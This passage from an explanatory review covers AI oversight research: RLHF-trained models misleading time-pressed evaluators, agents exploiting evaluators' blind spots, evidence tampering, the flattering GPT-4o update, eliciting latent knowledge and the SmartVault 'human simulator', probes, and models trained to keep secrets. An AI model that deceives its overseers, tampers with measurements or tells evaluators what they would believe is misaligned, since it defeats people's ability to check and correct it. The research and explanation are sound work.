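| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The model's accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. After the model's task-specific training, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The second row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On these questions, people found the later wrong answer more convincing than the earlier one.

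The evaluators made an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model's errors were harder to spot. It invented statistics and quotations that seemed relevant, and it argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Its programs were also more tangled, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

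The reading task mostly tests how well evaluators judge answers in limited time. The passage contained the evidence, but it ran to about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), more than most people can read in three minutes. The answer key came from people who had read the passage without a time limit. The programming task also tests skill, because the evaluator has to think of an input that will break the program. Neither task tests whether evaluators lack a concept they need to recognize the mistake, since any of them would have understood it if someone had pointed it out.

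Wen and colleagues also trained the model on a correct reward, given only for right answers or programs that passed every test. People judged its work on 160 of the original 250 questions. This time the work became more correct, and people's rate of approving wrong outputs rose much less. Evaluators often said they were unsure about its answers to the reading questions, because it had not been trained to explain them well. So the flawed reward, rather than optimisation itself, seems to have made people worse at judging. But developers can use a correct reward only on tasks where they can determine what is correct without human evaluators.

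### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the model had usually not seen the evidence during training either. The software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the questions, and it judged that they did not in 86% to 89% of cases. The reward model saw the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, whatever the question.

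The reading result still suggests that a confident argument can mislead people who are short of time, but it isn't a case of an AI drawing a distinction that its overseers cannot. A model that always answers "A" isn't hiding a truth that its evaluators missed. The evaluators had the complete story and were better informed than the model was in training.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward. They gave the complete story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. They conclude that the missing text fully explains why the original model's reward rose while its accuracy slipped. But when they cut the stories again and kept the newer model and new prompts, accuracy stayed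 near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text clearly explains why the model learned so little, but it is less clear why the original model got worse.

The researchers did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often people would approve the 28% of answers that the improved model still got wrong. They also did not rerun the training for the programming task, in which the software truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of the effect. The programming result therefore seems more reliable than the reading result, although it depends on ten students' judgments.

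In a reply that the critics published with their post, Wen and colleagues defend the flaws as part of the design. They say that a reward model without the story stands in for a person who has no time to check a long article, and that many developers with limited computing power shorten their inputs. They add that they never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. This is a reasonable defence of an experiment on weak supervision, but the paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention the missing text, so its figures are a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF weakens people's judgement. The models also had only about 7 billion parameters. Today's best models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but they may also defend their mistakes more persuasively.

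### Simulated evaluators

Researchers who simulate the evaluator can choose exactly what it cannot see and observe what the AI learns. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) placed an agent on a five-by-five grid with a diamond to reach and a ghost to avoid. Some squares were under oversight, and the agent could see which ones. If the agent finished on one of these squares, the simulated evaluator could tell whether the agent had reached the diamond or the ghost. Otherwise, the evaluator could tell only that the agent had reached one of them.

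The simplest training method subtracted a point when the evaluator saw the agent reach the ghost and awarded a point for any other arrival. In effect, the evaluator assumed that anything it couldn't identify was a diamond. The agent learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and to head for a nearby ghost without it. When there was no oversight, a ghost and a diamond earned the same reward, so the agent had no reason to walk past a ghost to a more distant diamond. This is deceptive inflation caused by missing information. Unlike in the reading task, the AI had the information that its evaluator lacked.

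Training only on the episodes that the evaluator could judge did not solve the problem, however long the training lasted. A comparison agent did eventually learn from the same reduced number of episodes, but these were drawn from the full set by an evaluator that could identify every destination. The first agent therefore failed because of which episodes were missing, not because of how few remained.

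Cloud and colleagues had more success with a method that controls which part of the network learns from which episode. They gave the network one module for diamonds and another for ghosts. When the evaluator could identify the destination, only the matching module learned from the episode. The other episodes trained the whole network as usual. The ghost module learned the skill of reaching ghosts, even ghosts the evaluator never identified. After training, the researchers steered the agent with only the diamond module. With 5% of squares under oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with 30%. The method needs an evaluator who can recognise a ghost at least sometimes, and a network that still behaves sensibly when part of it is removed. Cloud and colleagues concede that the second condition often won't hold outside their toy setting.

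Denison and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a chance to tamper with evidence. In Lang and Forré's summary, the model altered a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed that the model had completed a checklist. The evaluator again lacked information rather than skill, since anyone who compared the file with the work would have found the discrepancy. Wen and colleagues object that the experiment used rewards designed to be easy to exploit.

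These simulations show that an agent can learn to exploit a blind spot through ordinary training, without anyone intending it to. They also allow far more trials than any study of people. Cloud and colleagues' agents, for example, took 328 million steps in the grid. But the simulations can't show that people have the same blind spot, because the researchers put it there. They also leave out how people respond when something seems wrong. A person who noticed that the agent kept finishing on squares without oversight might become suspicious, while the simulated evaluator went on awarding points.

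### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues also tested their shopping chatbots on 200 people, comparing one trained on immediate ratings with one trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase. A language model gave the training ratings in both cases, so the study didn't test how well people could supply that feedback themselves.

Participants took the place of the simulated shopper. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

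| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (buying nothing = 0) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

In the first row, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one gave useful advice and the other left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A single fact was enough to separate the ratings by more than a point.

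Immediate ratings were sometimes informative. For the chatbot trained on outcomes, people who were happier with the conversation also tended to get more from their purchase. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the other chatbot. The participants were similar people doing the same task, so the reliability of an evaluator's rating depends partly on which AI they are rating. A developer who checks that ratings are accurate for one version of a model can't assume they will stay accurate after the model has been trained on them.

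The evaluators in this study lacked information that became available within minutes. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years for the outcome, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was overly flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A user who rates a single reply can't tell whether the model would praise anyone's idea. Testers who have talked to it for hours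 have a better chance of noticing.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings has already led commercial systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from training on the judgments of paid annotators, who have no personal stake in the answer and whom developers can instruct and check.

### How closely do paid evaluators look?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well paid evaluators keep track of their own verdicts. Fifty people recruited online did a standard preference task, in which they read two AI responses, picked the better one and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

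One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that connected the name with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

This experiment tests attention and memory. The evaluators were not experts, the texts were unfamiliar, and the page with the swapped response did not show the original for comparison. The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, since nobody swaps the responses in normal training. But the experiment does weaken one apparent safeguard, making evaluators explain their verdicts. When participants missed a swap, their explanations were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer couldn't have used length or writing time to tell them apart.

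To find out whether developers would notice errors in their preference data, Wu then trained reward models on data with increasing shares of labels flipped at random. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it prefers the better response in a pair. This accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped. The average difference between the scores of better and worse responses shrank much faster. It halved at about 16% flipped labels for a small reward model and about 33% for a larger one.

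With half the labels flipped, the data contained no information about which response was better. Wu used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses, then scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. The responses selected by the model trained on half-flipped labels were no better than random picks. But that model's own score for its selection rose with the number of responses available, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

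Labeling errors did more damage on close comparisons. Flipping the 30% of labels where the responses were most alike in quality reversed 40% of the small reward model's preferences, while flipping the 30% with the clearest differences reversed 23%. This is worrying because evaluators are probably also most likely to err on close comparisons. Real blind spots could be even harder to detect than Wu's flipped labels. If the same people label both the training data and the data used to check the reward model, they will make the same mistakes in both, and the reward model will score well for reproducing them.

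Some developers replace human evaluators with AI judges, but AI judges have weaknesses too. Wu told fifteen language models, none of them among today's strongest, that they had chosen a response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected. But one of these, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false statement in 52% of cases when its earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation, compared with 1.5% when it was. Most of the models also changed their verdicts when someone pressed them to.

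### A difference that experts cannot see

In all of these experiments, the evaluators could have seen the difference with more time, evidence or care. Radiologists seem to face a harder problem. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image-recognition models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. They report that radiologists widely believe people can hardly ever do this.

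The researchers measured success by the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The X-ray models did nearly as well on scans from hospitals they had not been trained on.

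Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue, and ruled out one candidate after another:

- Body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size together gave about 0.65.
- Removing the brightest parts of the X-ray, which include bone, left the score at about 0.95.
- In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole.
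- When a filter removed everything except fine detail, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The models still recognised race.

These radiologists have the concept of race, which the study treats as a social category rather than a biological one, but they have no concept for whatever in the image goes with it. Showing them the difference would test whether they could learn to check for it, but nobody knows where in the image it is. The study did not test whether radiologists could recognise race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared radiologists with a leading chest X-ray model and found that the model encoded far more information about patients' demographics, including race, than the radiologists did.

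The ability to recognise race is harmless in itself, but a model trained to find disease could use it without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital's doctors have missed a disease more often in Black patients. The hospital's records will then label many sick Black patients as healthy, and a model that can recognise race may learn to do the same. A radiologist who reviews the model's output one case at a time sees an ordinary X-ray and a plausible diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones, though their own experiments do not show that recognising race was the cause. Developers sometimes try to make a model fair by removing information about race from its input, but they can't do this if they can't identify the cues that reveal race.

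Overseers can still check for the harm without seeing the cue. If they know the recorded race and true diagnoses of many patients, they can compare the model's error rates between groups, as Gichoya and colleagues recommend. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports such a comparison across five datasets. The model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

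A later paper, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, reports a similar experiment on ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They were worse at predicting race, and much of what they had learned did not carry over. The experiments suggest that they inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. This doesn't settle how models predict race from X-rays, where they worked across hospitals and the characteristics that Gichoya and colleagues measured explained little. But Gichoya and colleagues allow that a combination of such characteristics could be part of the answer. If so, the models would be combining many small differences, each of which a radiologist might be able to see, into a pattern that no radiologist has learned to recognise.

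## Can an AI be trained to report what its overseers cannot see?

If an AI has information that its overseers lack, the overseers could try asking for it. But developers would first have to train the AI to answer honestly, even when nobody can check its answers. Christiano and colleagues call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is information that an AI uses internally and that its overseers cannot directly observe or check.

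They illustrate it with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and so many locks, doors and other devices that no person could work out how to use them all, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the latest video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show afterwards. A search procedure tries many sequences, and the AI carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best. But if a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a recording, the video looks as good as if the diamond were safe, so the search doesn't rule out plans that end this way. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on an arms race between people and their own security system.

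The predictor needs information about the recording to predict the false video. Developers could therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers plain questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases where people are sure what happened, for example because a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would hope its answers stay true when the AI does things people can't follow.

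### Two reporters with the same score

To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. Here is a small version of the two nets:

$$\text{People: } D \rightarrow V \leftarrow T \qquad\qquad \text{Predictor: } X_1, \ldots, X_n \rightarrow V \leftarrow W_1, \ldots, W_m$$

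$V$ is the video. In the people's net, $D$ is whether the diamond is on the pedestal and $T$ is whether someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor's net has a variable $X_i$ for what is at each point in the room and a variable $W_j$ for the signal on each wire in the camera, but it has neither $D$ nor $T$.

Developers want a *direct translator*, a reporter that maps the AI's own view of the situation into human concepts. It would check the points just above the pedestal and answer "yes" if they contain a diamond. But training might produce a *human simulator*, which takes only the predicted video from the predictor and answers as a person watching it would. Suppose people think there is a 5% chance of a theft and that one thief in a hundred could fake a flawless video. When they see a normal picture of the diamond, they conclude that it is there with probability $0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05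 \times 0.01)$, or about 99.9%, so the human simulator answers "yes".

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a photograph | Diamond, with the photograph's edge visible | No | No |
| A thief takes it and plays a flawless recording | Diamond | No | Yes |

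People can label the first three rows correctly, and both reporters get all three right. The reporters differ only on the last row, which people can't label. If training happens to produce the human simulator, asking it questions doesn't help, because the search will again favour thefts that people don't notice. The human simulator even has an advantage if people mislabel some cases, since it reproduces their mistakes and the direct translator does not.

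Christiano and colleagues don't define what it means for the predictor to "know" about the theft. They rely on clear cases, such as a system that correctly predicts the effects of a theft while its reporter denies that there was one.

### Labels from the person who planned the theft

The search for a solution is a game between two players. One proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation has to be coherent but doesn't have to be likely, because the goal is a method that works however the AI happens to think.

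In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator uses flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of their use, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the same wrong answer, which the operator can correct, while the direct translator answers correctly.

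However, a reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred flaws. It would then agree with the operator whenever the predictor's information allowed it, because the operator's trick used only ideas that people have. It would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human understands. Teaching the operator more, with an AI's help, would let the labels cover more attacks, but perhaps not all.

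### Penalising the human simulator

If labels can't separate the two reporters, developers can try to separate them by how they work. Training would then minimise

$$L + \lambda R,$$

where $L$ measures errors on the labelled questions, $R$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Since $L$ is the same for both reporters, the one with the smaller penalty wins. The difficulty is to find a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

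Penalizing complexity might favour the direct translator over the human simulator, but only while the predictor is fairly simple. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, which has a fixed size. The direct translator only needs a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, but that dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents solid objects, the entry for "diamond on the pedestal" is short. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the entry gets longer and may eventually be longer than the human model, in which case the penalty would favour the human simulator.

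Developers could penalise computation time instead. To answer a question, the human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning about the video, while the direct translator looks up something the predictor has already worked out. A larger predictor does more of this work in advance, so the direct translator might keep its advantage as AI systems grow. But if the training questions need only easy reasoning, the human simulator takes a modest, fixed amount of time, while the direct translator may have to consult a large share of a predictor with, say, $10^{13}$ variables, and so loses its advantage. Harder questions help only if the direct translator can answer them with less computation than the human simulator. A question about an encrypted message in the video wouldn't help, because neither reporter could decode it. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive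 than the earlier ones, and think a clever choice of questions might overcome it.

The two reporters also differ in when they can answer. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and later the screen rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has also predicted whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe. Penalising reporters for relying on variables computed late therefore favours the direct translator in this case.

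But a more careful thief might hack the camera in advance and take the diamond only if nobody could ever find out. After the hack, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A dishonest reporter can then answer sooner than an honest one, because it can say "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so.

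Developers could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors. This is meant to penalise the human simulator, which works with any predictor that produces a video, but not the direct translator, which works with only one because any other would store its information differently. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers if it is the wrong one. This check is easy to add if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might.

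People could also look for inconsistencies between cases. Suppose two thefts are nearly identical, but only one leaves a visible clue. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably a human simulator. To avoid suspicion, it would have to keep its false answers consistent across many cases, which might be harder than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story would still pass every check, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. How hard that story is to find depends mainly on how people reason, not on the size of the predictor, so for a large enough predictor, finding it could be easier than translating. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive.

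Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then held a competition for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Some entrants wanted to reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI, because true answers should be useful. But a dishonest reporter could use its choice among plausible answers as a code for useful information unrelated to what the answers mean. Others wanted to enlarge the predictor in small steps and update an honest reporter each time, hoping that a small update would always be easier than switching to simulating people. This could fail if the predictor acquires a completely new way of making predictions, because the reporter would need a new translation all at once.

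These counterexamples describe dishonest reporters that training could produce, but not how often it would produce them. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in every case.

### A theorem about feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that depends only on an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if the training feedback is perfect.

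One example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can make an informed guess about it. The developers see only these reports, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is *honest* if the AI considers no other answer more likely:

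$$\Pr_{\text{AI}}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\text{AI}}(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every } y',$$

where $o$ is what the AI observes. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts. A football referee who relies on a linesman can be honest and still wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations settle the question. This makes it natural to reward true answers and hope for honesty.

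The problem arises when the AI meets situations that training didn't cover. In one example, a wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. Suppose the person evaluating the AI's answers trusts the gauge, but the AI can tell from other evidence that it is windy.

| | In training, the gauge works | Later, the gauge jams |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | Windy | Windy |
| Evaluator's belief | Windy | No wind |
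| Honest AI's answer | "Windy" | "Windy" |
| Evaluation simulator's answer | "Windy" | "No wind" |

An *evaluation simulator* gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept. The human simulator is the case where the evaluator is human.

The proof compares two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator is never wrong in training, the same answers achieve both goals there. An AI that always gives the answer the evaluator believes therefore does as well as possible in training. If training could produce *any* AI that does this well, it could produce this one. By assumption, the evaluator is wrong in some situation outside training, and the AI will repeat the evaluator's mistake there.

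The assumption that training could produce any AI that does as well as possible already contains much of the conclusion. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy *indifferent* between two such AIs if the developers can't rule out either one. The result is therefore weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows that perfect feedback is not enough to be certain of getting an honest AI, but not how likely a dishonest one is.

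Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, then *every* AI that does as well as possible is an evaluation simulator. This result may matter more in practice than the one about perfect feedback. Suppose the evaluator is wrong about 5 questions in 100, always for the same predictable reason. An honest AI that knows the right answers scores 95, and an evaluation simulator scores 100. Random slips need not have this effect, because the AI can't predict them. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment made predictable mistakes, since they mostly relied on a few simple tests. Developers can leave doubtful questions out of training, but even if they remove every mistake, the theorem about perfect feedback still applies.

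Both results assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. When the developers ask about the wind, the AI has a variable for wind and knows that the question refers to it. But in the SmartVault, the predictor had variables only for points in space, and none for "diamond on the pedestal". The theorem therefore shows that honesty can fail to generalise even when the AI and the developers share variables. If the AI's concepts differ from human ones, that adds a further difficulty, and Friedl and colleagues note that it may then be unclear what an honest answer would be.

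The theorem doesn't apply if developers have reason to expect one kind of AI rather than the other. A penalty that actually favoured honest reporters would give them such a reason, and so would evidence that honesty on easy questions usually carries over to hard ones. Access to the AI's internal activity isn't enough by itself, because the SmartVault reporter reads the predictor's activity and can still turn out to be a human simulator.

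### From easy questions to hard ones

To find out which way training tends to go, researchers need questions they can answer but can treat as if they couldn't. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly if the name Alice was in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes if the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

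They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In the hardest test, a probe trained on Alice's easy questions had to classify answers to Bob's hard ones. Since Alice is always right, the probe could have learned to detect either what is true or what the model is about to say. These two possibilities resemble the direct translator and the human simulator.

The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, on the scale that Gichoya and colleagues used for their X-ray models, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best method thus recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two probes' scores.

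A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the results depended on which layer the probe read. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked what the model was going to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that gave a strong signal. This rule resembles the penalty for relying on late variables, which Christiano and colleagues had compared to attaching a reporter to every layer and preferring the early ones. Their example of the careful thief shows that the rule could fail, but it worked fairly well here.

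These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than the SmartVault because the models had learned from correct answers to Alice's hard questions. In the SmartVault, nobody has correct answers to the questions that matter most.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the SmartVault in short computer programs. Each program starts with a list that contains a diamond. Lines of code written for a "robber" and a "protector" then change the list, and three measurements check whether the diamond is still there. One measurement prints the list and looks for the word "Diamond". Some programs remove the diamond and change the printing function so that it always produces that word. A language model learned to predict the measurements, and the task was to tell whether the diamond was really there or the measurements had been faked. The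 researchers could use 5,000 simple programs without tampering and 20,000 harder ones, but not the right answers for the harder ones.

One of their methods looks for botched tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and one doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers train a probe to recognise such cases from the model's internal activity, then apply it to programs where all three measurements agree. This and three other methods did better than simple baselines on the diamond programs. On another task, distinguishing correct functions from those that merely passed their tests, no method came close to a classifier trained on the correct answers. Looking for botched tampering also works only if some attempts fail visibly, which a very capable AI might avoid.

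Training on easy cases doesn't always generalise in the right direction. In a test with stories about an AI that has to make a profit, probes trained on the easy cases often ranked faked successes above real ones.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests of unsupervised elicitation are too easy because truth is the most prominent feature of the data, true and false examples are equally common in training, and every question has a definite answer. For each property, they built datasets that lack it, and no method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The first challenge seems the most worrying for oversight, because what people would believe may be as prominent inside a model as what is true.

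Some training methods use no human labels, which at least avoids copying people's mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained this way was right 80% of the time on a task where human annotators were right 60% of the time. It did as well as a model trained on correct labels. But the method depends on the relevant concept already being prominent in the model. When the researchers preferred poems that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, and asked it only which poem was better, the method failed to recover their preference.

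*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how reliable each evaluation is, then asking it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The Alignment Research Center had earlier objected to similar proposals in its competition because no evaluation in training comes from an ideal evaluator. The model would therefore have to extrapolate, and it might behave as if its judge were a somewhat better human who still misses some kinds of tampering.

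If developers can't get a true answer from a model, they might settle for a warning. *Anomaly detection* compares the model's internal activity on a new question with its activity on trusted questions, and flags large differences. Mallen and colleagues used it to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's, with a score of up to 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tried many more detectors. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be useful when little is at stake.

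### Is the hidden knowledge really hidden?

Probing experiments often find that a model represents the right answer while giving the wrong one. A recent experiment found a more ordinary explanation for this than concealment.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a small language model could tell if conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet an internal probe could separate valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.96, even for types of argument it had not been trained on. It still scored about 0.90 when the invalid conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones, so it wasn't just picking up on vocabulary.

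Before a language model answers, it gives every possible next word a score. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes":

$$m = \text{score}(\text{yes}) - \text{score}(\text{no}).$$

When restricted to these two words, the model outputs "yes" whenever $m$ is above zero. Valid conclusions usually had a higher $m$ than invalid ones, and $m$ alone separated the two groups with a score of 0.89. But $m$ was above zero for all of them. Moving the dividing line from zero to a better value raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, with no need to look inside the network. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect.

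In this case most of the "hidden" knowledge was in the model's output scores, and the model had only a strong bias towards "yes". For a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from 0.076 to 0.008. This makes the comparison a useful test:

- If $m$ separates true from false but the answers don't, the model is badly calibrated, and adjusting the threshold should help.
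- If a probe succeeds and $m$ doesn't, the model has information that doesn't reach its answers, and overseers need access to its internal activity.
- If both fail, there may be nothing to elicit.

The test found little to elicit in a maze task, where the model read a list of moves and had to determine whether an ant had ended up at a given position. On long paths, $m$ scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the model probably had not computed the answer. On short paths, $m$ scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, which suggests that some information wasn't reaching the output.

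*MechELK* (2026) reports larger amounts of unspoken knowledge. Its method locates relevant features inside a model, tests whether they reflect real knowledge and then elicits that knowledge. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Villuri and colleagues' result raises the question of how much of this knowledge could have been found from the output scores alone. They also warn that the effect is easy to misread when models write free-form answers, where a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text did as well as probes or better.

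None of the models in these experiments was trained to keep a secret, so researchers have trained others to do so. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. The researchers could recover it both with methods that read the model's internal activity and with methods that used only its text.

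Cywiński, Ryd and other colleagues then made the test harder in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One of their models writes replies that fit a female user, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another language model, acting as an auditor, tries to discover the secret. The techniques that helped it most, in all three settings, required no access to the model's internal activity. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, and the model often reveals the secret when it completes the rest.

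*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report information in the model's internal states. The persona can use those states directly, whereas an outside probe has to decode them. But if the persona learned only from cases that people can check, it could still learn to report what they would believe.

Developers can try all these techniques on the models they already have, and a technique that uncovers a planted secret may also uncover one that nobody planted. But the auditor's task was easier than it would be with an AI that draws unfamiliar distinctions, because people already have concepts for a secret word or a user's gender and can recognise the answer when they hear it.

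## When can an AI's concepts be translated into human ones?

When an AI represents the world in variables that don't match any of its overseers' concepts, a direct translator has to compute each human concept from those variables. It can do this only if the variables contain the information needed, and the computation must also be reasonably short to be practical.

An *ontology mismatch* occurs when concepts in one ontology have no simple counterpart in another. The type of mismatch determines what an overseer loses.

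The AI's concepts may be finer than ours. The SmartVault's predictor stores what is at each point in space, while Christiano and colleagues suppose that a person thinks of the diamond only as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A direct translator can still give the owner a true answer, but the answer leaves out distinctions that the owner's concepts don't make. If a diamond two centimetres to the left of its usual place is resting on a trapdoor, "in the vault" is true but leaves out the diamond's exact position, which the owner needs to know.

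The AI's concepts may also be coarser than ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts how a society will change from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any individual wants or believes. If an overseer asks whether the people in one town are content, the AI will not have computed the answer. It could probably still predict what those people would say, but a reporter that answers this way is close to a human simulator, and training may well produce one.

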